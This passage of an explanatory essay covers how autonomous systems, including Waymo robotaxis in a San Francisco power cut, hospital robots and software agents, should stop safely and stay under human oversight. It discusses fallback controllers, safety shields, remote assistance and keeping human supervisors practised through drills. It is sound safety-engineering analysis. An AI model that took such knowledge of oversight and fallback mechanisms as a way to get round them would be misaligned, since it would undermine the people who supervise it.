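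San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, and to hold drills with city agencies that request them. The hospital could likewise send out only as many robots as its staff could handle in a power cut. A second nurse on call would eliminate most of the five-minute wait for 20 robots.

### When stopping is unsafe

During the power cut, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or flood. The outage also affected mobile networks, so an event that causes cars to send requests for help can also cut off that help.

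SFMTA acknowledges that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, defended Waymo's performance. Stopping may also have prevented crashes, though nobody can count them. But a stopped car can endanger people who are nowhere near it, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

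The fallback therefore needs to get the robot to a safe place as well as stop it. The hospital could mark bays where a stopped robot blocks nobody, and use the shield to ensure that the robot can always reach one without outside help. Being stopped in a doorway would become a forbidden state, so the robot would enter a doorway only if it had enough battery power to get through. If a person steps in front of the robot, it should still brake immediately, then move to a bay afterwards.

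Halting a software agent halfway through moving a database could leave both the old and new versions unusable. Developers can divide such work into steps that either finish completely or leave everything as it was, and let the agent stop only between steps.

Remote help can also make things worse, as it did in Tesla's Houston crash. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned said its driverless vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers, but the office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. The simple controller and the shield should therefore stay active while a person is helping.

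### Keeping the people who answer in practice

A supervisor gets little practice if the agent rarely calls. The hospital robot makes about 5,000 decisions a day, and one in 50,000 could cause a catastrophe. Even if the robot asked about all of these, the hospital would get one such call every ten days. If ten nurses shared these calls, each nurse would get one every 100 days.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* warns, much like Bainbridge's "irony of automation", that supervisors lose skill as the system improves. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots relied too much on an automated system and made errors in about 55% of scenarios where they had the information to catch its mistakes. The article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, and rules requiring supervisors to show they can overrule the system.

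The article is an opinion piece and offers little direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents. The risk of losing skills also depends on the job. Nurses deal with patients all day, so they are unlikely to forget how to recognise one in danger, but they could easily forget how to take control of a robot. A lawyer who only checks contracts written by an AI could lose the skill needed to check them.

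Drills can provide much of the missing practice. One simulated emergency every two weeks would give each nurse 26 a year, compared with about four real ones. The hospital could also measure how quickly nurses respond and how often they choose the right action. The drills take time, and too many could make nurses treat a real call as another drill.

Hospitals could instead share a team of specialists. Ten people covering ten such hospitals would receive about one dangerous call a day, so each would handle one every ten days. A power cut in one city would be easier for them to manage, because calls from the other hospitals would not increase. But they would know less about each building than its nurses do, and a faulty software update could make the robots in all ten hospitals call at the same time.
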